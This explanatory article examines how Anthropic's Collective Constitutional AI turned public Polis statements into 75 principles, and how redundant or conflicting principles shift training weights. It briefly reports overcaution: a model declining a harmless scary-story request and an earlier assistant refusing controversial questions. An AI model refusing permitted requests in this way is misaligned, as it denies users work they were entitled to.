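# Contradictory and redundant statements in publicly sourced AI constitutions

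## What is a publicly sourced AI constitution, and why do its statements overlap or conflict?

A publicly sourced AI constitution is a written set of principles for training or steering an AI model, with content that comes from the public. Developers usually write such documents themselves. In the public version, people propose short *statements*, such as "The AI should not lie", and vote on one another's proposals. Organisers then turn the popular statements into *principles*, which are instructions that a model can use. A principle is usually a reworded statement or a merger of several.

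Publicly sourced AI constitutions grew out of Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote the first principles themselves. They called their process fairly ad hoc and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape AI. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the partners asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says the method was attractive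 because written principles steer a model directly, so outsiders can both supply the rules and understand them.

In May 2023, the non-profit organisation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 for trials of a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October 2023. The results would not bind the company, which cared more about better processes than about the particular answers. A committee of employees and outside experts chose the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's January 2024 review, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Some teams drafted common rules, and others kept differing views side by side. OpenAI listed the tension between reaching consensus and representing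 diversity as one of the programme's lessons, and announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported in January 2026 that Anthropic was moving away from training its Claude models on a simple list of principles. The organisers of the 2023 experiment, however, had to produce a list, and repetition and conflict in it might matter because of how Constitutional AI uses such a list.

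### How Constitutional AI uses a principle

Training has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that people or another model wrote to draw out harmful content. It then uses a principle to criticise its answer and rewrites the answer accordingly. Bai and colleagues repeated this four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

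In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two responses to a prompt, and the procedure draws one principle at random. A separate model, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model and Anthropic later called the grader, receives the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked A and B. It picks the response that fits the principle better. The training data record the strength of its preference, for example 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The researchers use many such labels to train a preference model, which gives any response a score, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores. In 2022 these machine-made labels covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

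Bai and colleagues used 16 principles and 182,831 such comparisons. If every principle was equally likely to be drawn, each would decide about 11,400 comparisons, and an idea that appeared in two principles would come up about twice as often as an idea that appeared in one. Bai and colleagues describe many of the principles in their original list as quite similar. Because each comparison used a single principle, the grader never had to weigh one principle against another.

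### How Polis collects statements and votes

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered their statements on Polis, an open-source platform from 2012. Its developers describe the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The organisers pose a question and usually write some *seed statements* so that the first visitors have something to vote on. A participant sees one statement, chooses agree, disagree or pass, and then sees another. Participants can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, because the designers left out discussion threads to keep people on topic.

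A weighted lottery picks the next statement. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains in *Comment Routing* that the weights favour statements that help to locate a participant among the opinion groups, are likely to foster consensus, or are new. Frequent passes lower a statement's weight, since they may mean that its wording is unclear. In the formula of Small and colleagues, the bonus for newness multiplies a statement's weight by 9 before anyone has voted on it and by 1.5 after 20 votes, and the whole product is then squared.

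Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and sorts people who vote alike into between two and five opinion groups. It can then score each statement for *group-aware consensus* (GAC), the estimated share of agreement in each group, multiplied across the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+A_g(s)}{2+N_g(s)}$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $N_g(s)$ is the number in that group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when there are no votes. If 90 of 100 voters agree in one group and 40 of 50 in the other, the score is about 0.70. If only 10 of the 50 agree, the score falls to 0.19, although two thirds of all voters still support the statement. Multiplying the groups' estimates thus protects a group that dissents from the majority. The groups are derived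 from the whole table of votes, but once they are set, a statement's score depends only on the votes on that statement.

### Why people submit the same idea twice

Statements are *redundant* when they express the same idea or when one contains the other. Participants in the Anthropic experiment submitted both "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". They also voted on "The AI must be fair and impartial" and "The AI should be fair", where the first statement contains the second.

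Such pairs arise mainly because hardly anyone reads the whole list before adding to it. According to *Moderation*, the Computational Democracy Project's guide for organisers, the average participant votes 20 to 60 times, while a conversation among thousands of people can hold 1,000 statements or more. A typical participant in a conversation that size therefore votes on at most about 2 to 6 per cent of the statements. People who arrive early also miss later statements unless they return. Small and colleagues observe that effective duplicates become more likely as a conversation grows.

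The instructions in the Anthropic experiment, which Huang and colleagues reproduce, invited participants to add a rule if they thought a good one was missing. Participants had to judge that from the part of the list they had seen. The organisers made them cast up to 30 votes before adding anything, which helped to reduce duplicates but did not eliminate them. Anthropic later said it removed repeated statements partly because some participants might never have seen a similar idea that someone had already submitted.

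Polis, as Small and colleagues described it, could not detect repeated statements. It used no language processing, so it could run in Traditional Chinese without adaptation, but it also treated two wordings of one idea as separate statements. Its developers suggested showing participants similar statements as they typed, though they wanted more study of how this would affect voting. In the meantime, moderators had to find the duplicates. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber, participants submitted nearly 200 statements, and 98 remained after moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or already expressed in other words.

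Moderators have to use judgement even in easy cases. The Computational Democracy Project's guide gives "We need better traffic management" and "Traffic management has been really bad" as an example of duplicates, and tells moderators to reject the second if they have accepted the first. But someone could agree with the complaint in the second statement and reject the demand in the first because they want the city to spend its money on something else. The guide also tells moderators to keep both statements where the meanings differ subtly, but moderators have to decide for themselves when they do.

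### Why popular statements pull in opposite directions

Two statements are *contradictory* when no response can follow both in any case where both apply. The Anthropic experiment's organisers deliberately included such a pair among the seed statements they wrote to cover a range of views. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The AI cannot follow both when the two interests conflict.

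Statements *in tension* are harder to spot, because a model can follow both in many cases and has to choose between them only in some. The finished constitution from that experiment includes a principle favouring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and another against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. A model can follow both when asked for the capital of France, but if a user describes a noise from an old car and asks what is wrong with it, the most helpful response may be a good guess, which the second principle discourages. Developers' own rules can conflict in the same way. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions.

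Whether two statements contradict each other or are only in tension can depend on how one reads them. Under another pair of seeds, the AI should protect free speech, even when content is offensive, and should not say racist or sexist things. A model can easily do both if "free speech" covers what users may write, but the two conflict if it covers whatever users may ask the model to write.

Polis makes it easy to agree with both statements in such a pair, because participants vote on one statement at a time and have unlimited votes. Small and colleagues state that the method assumes no relationships between statements, except that they can be compared. They also concede that it does poorly at ranking or prioritising, and proposed letting participants mark the statements that matter most to them. Participants in the Anthropic experiment were instructed to vote and to add missing rules, but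 not to say which rule should give way in a conflict.

Good moderation may make conflicts between statements worse. The Computational Democracy Project advises organisers to split any statement that holds more than one idea, because nobody can tell which part a voter agreed with. But a strict moderator might split "The AI should be helpful unless it is unsure of the facts" into two statements, removing the "unless" that settled the conflict between them.

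All Our Ideas, another online platform, shows people two statements at a time and asks which they prefer. Small and colleagues consider this better suited to ideas that everyone likes but people rank differently. Anthropic reports that the team debated using the platform almost until launch, and built a prototype before abandoning it. Pairwise votes would have recorded priorities that Polis did not, but they would probably have removed only part of the difficulty, because a general preference for accuracy over helpfulness does not settle what to tell the owner of the car.

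GAC also removes some contradictions. When rival groups back opposite statements, each group's dissent lowers the score of the other's statement, so both tend to drop out. The seed pair on the common good and individual liberty, for example, failed for lack of consensus across the groups. But GAC doesn't remove a contradiction when the same people support both statements, as they easily may with helpfulness and caution, because each statement can score highly on its own.

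Both principles then go into the constitution, and the grader is given one at random for each comparison. Suppose it compares a bold answer about the car with a cautious one, and gives the bold answer a probability of 0.8 under the helpfulness principle and 0.3 under the principle about confidence. If the two principles come up equally often for such questions, the labels average 0.55, and the preference model learns a slight lean towards boldness that no participant voted for and no organiser chose. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is real, and Huang and colleagues adopted it unchanged from Bai and colleagues. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently of one another and left the trade-offs to the model, and that choosing between conflicting principles "will need much more human input and care".

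## How did Collective Constitutional AI turn 1,127 statements into 75 principles?

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment turned public statements into principles in four steps. The organisers moderated statements as they came in, selected those with the widest support, merged those that repeated one another, and reworded the results as instructions for a grader. Voting ended before the last three steps began, so nobody voted on the merged or reworded texts.

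### Collecting the statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. The organisers admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and sent in off-topic statements. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people with some interest in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed it would add little bias because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but reading about and discussing AI is a stricter test than having heard of it.

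The organisers opened the voting with 21 seed statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's own constitution. Starting with 21 is typical, as *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found a median of 23 seeds across 119 Polis conversations. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made much difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them and the list later grew to 275 statements.

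Huang and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the seeds with the finished constitution, and making one only partly supports them. By a hand count, nine of the 21 seeds appear in the constitution in recognisable wording, either alone or merged with other statements, so the organisers wrote all or part of about one principle in eight. Participants might have proposed some of the same ideas anyway. For example, one seed was that the AI shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else, and a participant submitted "The AI should never be harmful to anyone".

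The organisers had modified Polis so that participants cast up to 30 votes before adding a statement, which helped to reduce both nonsense and repetition. Voting first let participants see what a usable statement looked like. It also gave them a modest chance of finding that someone else had already submitted their idea, since 30 statements are only about 11 per cent of the final 275.

Participants cast 38,252 votes in total. The paper and Anthropic's 2023 post both give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 divided by 1,002 participants is about 38. The published average may come from dividing by the 1,127 statements instead, or by a larger number of participants, counted before the organisers removed invalid ones. A chart in the paper does include the removed participants because it shows the raw data. Its two opinion groups contain 708 and 386 people, 92 more than the final 1,002.

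### Removing three quarters of the statements

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It rejected statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible, and those about a product's capabilities instead of its values. It removed 852 of the 1,127 statements (76 per cent), leaving 275.

The moderators removed some statements because a constitution could not put them into effect. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and a statement about keeping up with current events because a constitution cannot supply new training data. Anthropic listed other removals as judgement calls on which reasonable people could disagree, including the removal of one participant's proposal to deny people with a criminal record access to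 AI.

Where they could, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". Gelauff explains that an organiser cannot edit a statement in standard Polis and has to reject it and submit a replacement. Polis doesn't notify participants whether their statements were accepted. If the organisers' modified version worked in the same way, some of the 852 rejected statements were kept in reworded form.

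A rejection rate of 76 per cent is high even for Polis. Gelauff separates conversations in which people vote on nearly every statement from open-ended ones, in which the median participant votes on about 15 per cent of the statements. Anthropic's conversation was open-ended, with 275 statements and 38 votes per participant. Across Gelauff's 64 open-ended conversations, organisers rejected 45 per cent of participants' statements and never ruled on another 16 per cent. Anthropic's higher rate may come from its survey recruits, who wrote more than one statement each on average, although many of them may have had little to add. In Gelauff's data, only 16 per cent of people wrote a statement.

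Neither the paper nor the 2023 post gives the number of statements that moderators removed as duplicates. Huang and colleagues put the anonymised data and their code in a public repository, but a standard Polis export would not supply the number. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, such a file marks each statement 1 if moderators allowed it, −1 if they rejected it and 0 if they did neither, with no field for the reason. To count the duplicates, someone would have to read the 852 rejected statements and judge which of them repeated others. The merging table that the organisers later published covers only the repetition that got past moderation, which could be the smaller part of the total.

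### Selecting the statements with the widest support

To choose among the 275 statements, the organisers ranked them by group-aware consensus (GAC). The standard Polis method sorted participants into two opinion groups, A and B, so each statement's score was the estimated share of agreement in A multiplied by the share in B. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The organisers used Anthropic's own constitution to decide how far down the ranking to go. They were using Anthropic's training algorithms without modification and thought these were more likely to work on a document of similar length and density. Anthropic's constitution has 58 principles, but a single principle can contain several ideas. The first, for example, favours freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". The organisers therefore counted ideas instead of principles and found 95 distinct ones. Two people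 then separately broke the public statements down into ideas and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team went down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723.

A statement reaches 0.723 if 85 per cent of each group agree with it, or if 95 per cent of one group and 76 per cent of the other do. A statement that only 70 per cent of one group agree with fails even if everyone in the other group agrees. Group B had roughly half as many members as Group A, but could block a statement just as easily.

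Most statements were popular, so many scored close to the cut-off. A statement at the median of 0.70 could have had 84 per cent agreement in each group, one percentage point too low to pass. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that chance mattered near the cut-off. If people had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139, some 90 from Group A and 49 from Group B. With samples of that size, the GAC of a statement near the cut-off has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.05. That is twice the distance between the median and the cut-off, so a different thousand Americans with the same opinions would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

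The cut-off also depended on how finely the two people divided ideas. If they had counted honesty and truthfulness as one idea instead of two, they would have needed more statements to reach 95 ideas, which would have lowered the cut-off. But they would also have counted fewer than 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution, which would have partly offset the change.

The opinion groups also depend on the method. Gelauff recomputed the groups in 112 conversations from the final votes. In only 70 of them did the number of groups match what Polis had reported, and most of the others had more groups than reported. Huang and colleagues calculated their groups from cleaned data and published the calculation, so other researchers can check whether the result of two groups was stable. A third group would have added a third factor to every score and might have changed the order of the statements.

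Huang and colleagues mention that they could have kept all the statements and sampled those with higher GAC more often in training, which would have removed the need for a cutoff. They could also have stopped at 58 principles. They acknowledge that no "true" reference point existed, and they went by the number of ideas because it made the two constitutions easier to compare.

Some statements fell well short of the cutoff, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion". The organisers had tagged eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, including those on free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities. None of the eight appears verbatim in the principles, although one principle mentions conspiracy theories.

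### Merging the repetitions

Three people independently marked the statements that repeated one another and wrote replacements, then settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the three disagreed, but they published a table that shows the original statements beside the new ones in 16 rows, one per theme.

By a count from the table, 72 statements became 34 principles. The other 41 of the 75 principles presumably came from one statement each, so about 113 statements would have passed the cut-off. That is 41 per cent of the 275 statements, as expected if the cut-off was slightly above the median.

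The three rows below come from that table. They leave out the opening "The AI should" and shorten some of the wording.

| Theme | Statements people voted on | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism | not say racist or sexist things; not encourage racism; not discriminate on race or sexual preference | not say or encourage racist or sexist things, or discriminate on race or sexual preference |
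| Control of humans | never control humans; not rule humans; not have the ambition to rule or lead humans | never control, rule or lead humans, or try to |
| | always be an assistant to all human beings; be humans' helpers | be humanity's helpers and an assistant to all human beings |
| | not act in a way that might threaten humanity; not wish to eradicate humans | not act in a way that might threaten humanity, or act to eradicate it |
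| | be clear in its intentions | unchanged |
| | respect human autonomy | unchanged |
| Objectivity | not have bias; be unbiased; be objective and unbiased regardless of topic; remain as objective as possible* | be as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic |
| | encourage the user to look to other sources*; warn users to do outside research or not rely on it alone | encourage users to look to other sources or not rely on it alone |
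| | give objective information on all sides of a question or political disagreement; present all sides of a situation; provide balanced information on both sides of the political spectrum | provide balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation |
| | show concern for all, not inject its opinion and stick with facts; remain unbiased and state only proven facts | stick with facts over opinion |

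\* Two halves of one statement, which the organisers divided between two mergers.

Even the merger that looks simplest, on racism and sexism, extends what people had voted on. One statement was against encouraging racism, and its replacement is against encouraging sexism too. The organisers didn't ask voters about this addition, though most would probably have approved. The organisers left several related statements out of the merger, so the finished constitution has separate principles on hatred and bigotry, hate speech, universal equality and accepting different types of people.

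In the row on control, the organisers grouped nine statements under one theme and kept five separate ideas. They kept respect for autonomy separate from the ban on ruling people, which makes sense because an assistant could ignore a user's wishes about their own life without ruling anybody. The mergers also changed some statements about what an AI wants into statements about what it does. "Ambition" to rule became trying to rule, and a "wish" to eradicate humans became an act. A grader that sees only a written response may find acts easier to judge, but the new wording no longer covers the hidden aims that may have worried a participant who agreed to the original statements.

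The organisers compressed the objectivity row the most, from ten statements to four, and lost some detail. They replaced two statements about politics with one that covers any situation. "Only proven facts" became a preference for facts over opinion, which an unproven factual claim can satisfy. The organisers kept lack of bias, outside sources, balance and facts as separate principles instead of merging them into a single principle on objectivity. In a separate row, they merged "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial".

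The published table has at least two errors. In the row on diversity, the column of original statements repeats two statements about asking the user for clarification, which belong in the next row. The web version of the paper by Huang and colleagues has the same mistake. The note beside the replacement refers to three statements, so three originals are missing. Readers therefore cannot see which original contributed which part of the long principle about races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds.

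The second error is in the row on helpfulness. According to the note, the organisers kept the first of two statements, which a participant wrote, but they kept the wording of the second, "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", which was one of their own seed statements. The two mean nearly the same thing, so the error matters little.

A third apparent error comes from copying. Some text copies of the paper omit "The AI should be honest" from the row on reliability, so they list 12 statements although the notes refer to a thirteenth. The web version lists all 13, and the notes match it.

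The paper and the 2023 post differ on when the merging took place. According to the paper, the organisers first selected statements by GAC, then removed and merged duplicates in one step. According to the post, they began by removing duplicates from the 275 statements, found the result imperfect, and went through the list again to combine similar ideas. The order could affect the result because, if the organisers removed duplicates first, they may have had to choose between two wordings with different scores and could have discarded the one that would have passed the cut-off. If they selected first, every statement they merged had already passed by itself. The table gives no scores, so it does not show which account is right.

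The paper and the post also differ in their reasons for removing duplicates, though both raise the concern that repeated statements would give an idea extra weight just because some people had not seen it on the list. In the paper, Huang and colleagues call deduplication the more principled choice and say that they wanted to adhere to the public voice, even though Anthropic's own constitution contains repetition. The post focuses more on practical risk. The organisers did not know how training would work with a long and homogeneous constitution, and they combined statements partly to match the denser style of a document that they knew had worked. They also conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and wrote that they were "not sure" they had made the right trade-off. In the paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that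 merging may distort public input, but do not mention this doubt.

### Turning rules into comparisons

Participants had voted on statements about what the AI should or should not do, a form the organisers considered more natural for the public. The grader in Constitutional AI has to pick one of two responses, so the organisers rewrote each statement by hand to begin "Choose the response that", and tried to change as little as possible. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting principles.

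Many statements barely changed. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the "most respectful" response. Absolute rules changed more. One seed statement was "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity". In the merging table, "never" became "not", and the final principle is to choose the response that seems least likely to give information "without high confidence in the validity of that information".

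Suppose a user asks when a small local bridge opened, and the model does not know. One response states that it was 1931, and the other guesses the 1930s. The original rule forbids both because the AI should have admitted that it didn't know. Under the principle, the grader picks the vaguer guess and training rewards it, so the rewording weakened the rule for cases where both responses break it. Now suppose both responses rest on solid knowledge, but one is more detailed. Both satisfy the original rule, but the grader may still prefer the shorter one because it takes fewer risks, which makes the principle stricter than the rule in such cases.

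Much of this change comes from the training method, because a grader comparing two responses has to prefer one of them whatever the wording. The organisers considered a template that would have kept the participants' own words, including "never", by asking the grader to choose the response "most consistent with" a statement quoted verbatim. They decided against it because it departed from the style of the constitution that they knew worked. Two principles still include a flat prohibition after the comparison, one against choosing responses that show users how to harm themselves and the other against advice on unlawful acts.

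In a few cases the rewording changed what a rule was about. The statement that the AI should never sexually harass users became a principle favouring the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This shifted the focus from what the AI does to how users see it, which would matter if a user took offence at a factual answer about sex. Another principle favours the response that is "least scary", with no exception for people who want to be scared. When Huang and colleagues asked the finished model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The refusal is consistent with the principle's wording, though it is only one example.

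The organisers also seem to have turned at least one prohibition into a positive aim. None of the 75 principles directly matches "Ai should not lie", and the one most likely derived from it favours the response that is "as truthful as possible". In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that such a change can matter even when the two forms seem to mean the same. They had a language model choose between pairs of responses under many different principles, and compared its choices with people's. Positively worded principles, such as one favouring the most reliable response, matched people's choices better than negatively worded ones, such as one favouring the least unreliable. However, models they trained on a constitution followed the negative principles better.

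Kyrychenko and colleagues left the public constitution out of their own collection of principles because researchers had modified what the public wrote. Instead, they went back to the statements that participants had most agreed and most disagreed with. To reduce the influence of researchers, they had a language model reword each statement, first into a sentence beginning "The assistant should" and then into one beginning "Choose the response that". They checked all 185 results by hand and found that 88.5 per cent needed no correction. One of the principles that did need correction favoured the response that "seems like a friend", when the assistant, not the response, should seem like one.

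## Does it matter if a constitution says the same thing several times?

Repeating an idea gives it more weight in Constitutional AI, because the method picks principles at random with equal probability. If five of 75 principles express an idea, the grader applies it in about 6.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 1.3 per cent if only one does.

Many of these draws have little effect, because many principles have no bearing on a given prompt. A principle about scams hardly helps a grader choose between two poems. How often the relevant principles come up relative to one another matters more. Suppose a wheelchair user asks how to get around a museum, and the grader compares a long answer covering every entrance and lift with a short one. In this invented example, the grader gives the long answer a probability of 0.8 under a principle about disability access and 0.1 under a principle about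 clear and concise answers. Before the organisers of the Anthropic experiment merged similar statements, their actual list had three statements on disability access and two on clarity, so the labels would have averaged 0.52 and slightly favoured the long answer. The final constitution has one principle on each, so the labels would average 0.45 and favour the short answer.

The effect of repetition may depend on how developers use the list. Clifford, Amir and Findeis (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a plain list of principles does not specify how to combine them. When they applied the same principles to pairs of responses, a language model acting as judge and a majority vote of the principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. In a majority vote, each copy of a principle adds a vote, so an idea with enough copies could win every time.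 A model that reads the whole list at once might or might not give a repeated principle extra attention.

### The organisers' debate

The organisers merged duplicate statements so that repetition would not accidentally give an idea more weight, but they debated the decision because repetition might also show what most people cared about. Someone who writes a rule probably thinks it is important, and Polis gave participants no other way to say so. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all statements equally even though some probably mattered more to people than others.

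The case for keeping duplicates was weaker by the time the organisers merged statements, because moderators had already rejected duplicates throughout the voting. The remaining copies were worded differently enough to get past the moderators, so their number depended on how many ways an idea could be phrased as well as on how many people cared about it. Fifty participants could have submitted "AI should not lie" and left a single statement on the list. One participant could also have written several versions of a favourite idea. To measure how many people raised each idea, the organisers would have had to count the rejected statements too.

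Anthropic's own constitution is much more repetitive. Huang and colleagues note that the word "harmless" appears in it six times. In the list that Anthropic published beside the public one, four consecutive principles are almost identical. They all favour the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive, whether to a non-Western audience, a non-Western tradition, people with a non-Western education or background, or people from less industrialised, rich or capitalistic countries. In a count of the two lists, 19 of Anthropic's 58 principles contain "harm" or a word formed from it, compared with five of the 75 public principles.

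Anthropic had already trained working models on this constitution, so repetition does not ruin training. But the organisers removed repetition from only one of the two constitutions, which makes their two models harder to compare. Any difference in behaviour could come from the ideas in each constitution or from how often it repeats them.

The organisers could also have decided wording and weight separately, for example by merging three statements into one principle and then sampling it three times as often.

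### How merging changed the balance

The published merging table lets us estimate how much weight each theme gained or lost. The figures below come from a new calculation, not from the paper. The calculation treats each row as a theme, counts statements by the table's numbering, and uses the estimate that about 113 statements became 75 principles.

| Theme | Statements before | Share of draws | Principles after | Share of draws |
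|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, factuality and honesty | 13 | 11.5% | 8 | 10.7% |
| Objectivity | 10 | 8.8% | 4 | 5.3% |
| Control of humans | 9 | 8.0% | 5 | 6.7% |
| Avoiding harms | 6 | 5.3% | 3 | 4.0% |
| Disability access | 3 | 2.7% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Lawfulness | 3 | 2.7% | 2 | 2.7% |
| Any single unmerged statement | 1 | 0.9% | 1 | 1.3% |

The shares are approximate because some statements are missing from the printed table and the rows leave out related principles elsewhere in the constitution. Counting only the printed statements would change no share by more than one percentage point.

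Merging shortened the list by a third, so a theme kept the same share of the list only if it also lost about a third of its statements. Lawfulness kept its share, and reliability nearly did. Objectivity lost two fifths of its share, and disability access lost half. Each statement that the organisers did not merge, including the one behind the principle that favours the "least scary" response, increased its share by about half.

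These changes depended on how finely the organisers divided each theme. The three statements on disability were that the AI should be adaptable and flexible, that it should be accessible, and that it should be understanding. These seem at least as different as telling the truth and not lying, which the organisers kept as separate principles. If they had turned the disability statements into two principles, the theme would have kept almost all of its share.

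It is hard to tell whether halving the weight of disability access affected the model. Huang and colleagues tested for social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that leave out key information to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories. The improvement was especially large for disability, and they suggest that the constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. If so, one principle in 75 was enough to make a difference. But their 2023 post also reports an especially large improvement for physical appearance, which none of the public principles mentions, so broader principles on equality and fair treatment may account for much of the improvement in both categories.

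### The repetition that survived

The final constitution still repeats itself, most of all on truthfulness. By a loose count, 12 of the 75 principles concern it, or about one draw in six. They favour the response that:

- is as reliable, honest and close to the truth as possible
- gives information in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner
- is as truthful as possible
- is most grounded in facts and most accurate
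- keeps to facts rather than opinion
- is most kind, honest, objective and helpful
- is most open and honest
- is least intended to provide misinformation
- least endorses misinformation, conspiracy theories or violence
- is least likely to give information without high confidence in it
- admits to not having definite answers
- identifies itself as coming from an AI and does not deceive

Some of these statements add something the others don't. For example, a model can be truthful about the facts and still fail to mention that it is an AI. Other statements, such as the first and the third, are hard to tell apart.

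The organisers reduced the accidental weighting but did not eliminate it, because other repetitions do not appear in the merging table. One principle favours the response that shows "a knowledge of boundaries" and another favours the one that "most respects personal boundaries". Separate principles oppose hateful responses, hatred or bigotry, and hate speech. The constitution also favours the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" response and the "most acceptable" one, and a grader could read all three as an instruction to pick the better answer.

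### Clones in voting theory

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. They call a group of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a particular outsider wins or whether some member of the group wins. Elections in which each voter picks one candidate fail this test because two similar candidates can split their supporters and let a third candidate win.

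*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and an algorithm uses the comparisons to score each response. The paper proves that the standard algorithm is sensitive to clones, using an example with three responses. People prefer A to B in 64 per cent of comparisons, B to C in 64 per cent, and C to A in 55 per cent. The algorithm ranks responses by their average win rate, which puts A first. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent that it usually beats and A another that it usually loses to, so B moves into first place although nobody's opinion has changed.

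To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response. They represent responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original and barely changes the weights of the other responses. They prove that, with these weights, adding a copy changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that people rate similar responses similarly and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

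Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard algorithm, while the weighted scores hardly changed. They built the test to illustrate the problem, and state that it does not show how common near-copies are in practice.

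The proof does not carry over directly to a constitution. In preference data, the copies are among the responses that people judge, whereas in a constitution they are among the principles used to judge responses. Repeating a principle is therefore more like giving a voter a second ballot than adding a near-identical candidate. Both cases rest on the assumption that a copy adds little information. That is reasonable for two descriptions of Paris that differ by one adjective, but the organisers debated whether it holds for public input, since a second person submitting an idea may be evidence that people care about it.

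A closer match is a method for choosing which posts to show in a news feed, from Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*. Like Constitutional AI, their feed draws items at random from a list. If every post has the same chance, someone who adds $\ell$ similar posts to a feed of $n$ gets a share of $\ell/(n+\ell)$, which approaches 100 per cent as $\ell$ grows. The simplest remedy is to sort the posts into groups of copies, give every group the same total weight and divide it equally among the members:

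$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\text{number of groups}\times\text{size of the group containing }x}$$

If the organisers of the Anthropic experiment had sorted their statements into 75 groups, each of the three disability statements would have had a weight of 1/(75 × 3), or about 0.44 per cent. Together they would have had 1.3 per cent, the same as the merged principle. The organisers could therefore have kept the substance of every statement people voted on while giving each idea the same weight as in the merged list.

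However, statements do not always fall into neat groups. "Reliable" is close to "honest", and "honest" to "admit to flaws", but "reliable" is not very close to "admit to flaws". Berriaud and colleagues deal with this by linking all statements within a certain distance of one another and treating statements with exactly the same links as a group. They calculate the weights, repeat the process for every distance up to a limit, and average the results. They prove that this method puts an upper limit on the total weight of a cluster of near-copies, and that the limit does not depend on the number of copies.

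An earlier paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025), criticises the weighting method that Procaccia and colleagues use because it can give two nearly identical items very different weights. In one example, Procaccia and colleagues add a near-copy of a response that has a weight of 0.375. The copy then gets about 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. If organisers weighted a constitution this way, one participant's wording could take nearly all the weight from another's similar wording.

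All these methods also need someone to decide how to measure distance. For a constitution, a measure based on wording might place a statement that puts individual liberty above collective welfare close to its opposite. The two would then share weight as if they were copies. None of these researchers tested their weights on a constitution.

### Has anyone trained models with and without duplicates?

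Nobody appears to have published a comparison of two models whose constitutions differ only in their duplicate statements. The closest experiment is by Kyrychenko and colleagues, who trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on a subset of 15. They chose the 15 partly for low redundancy, which they judged from the choices a language model made under each principle.

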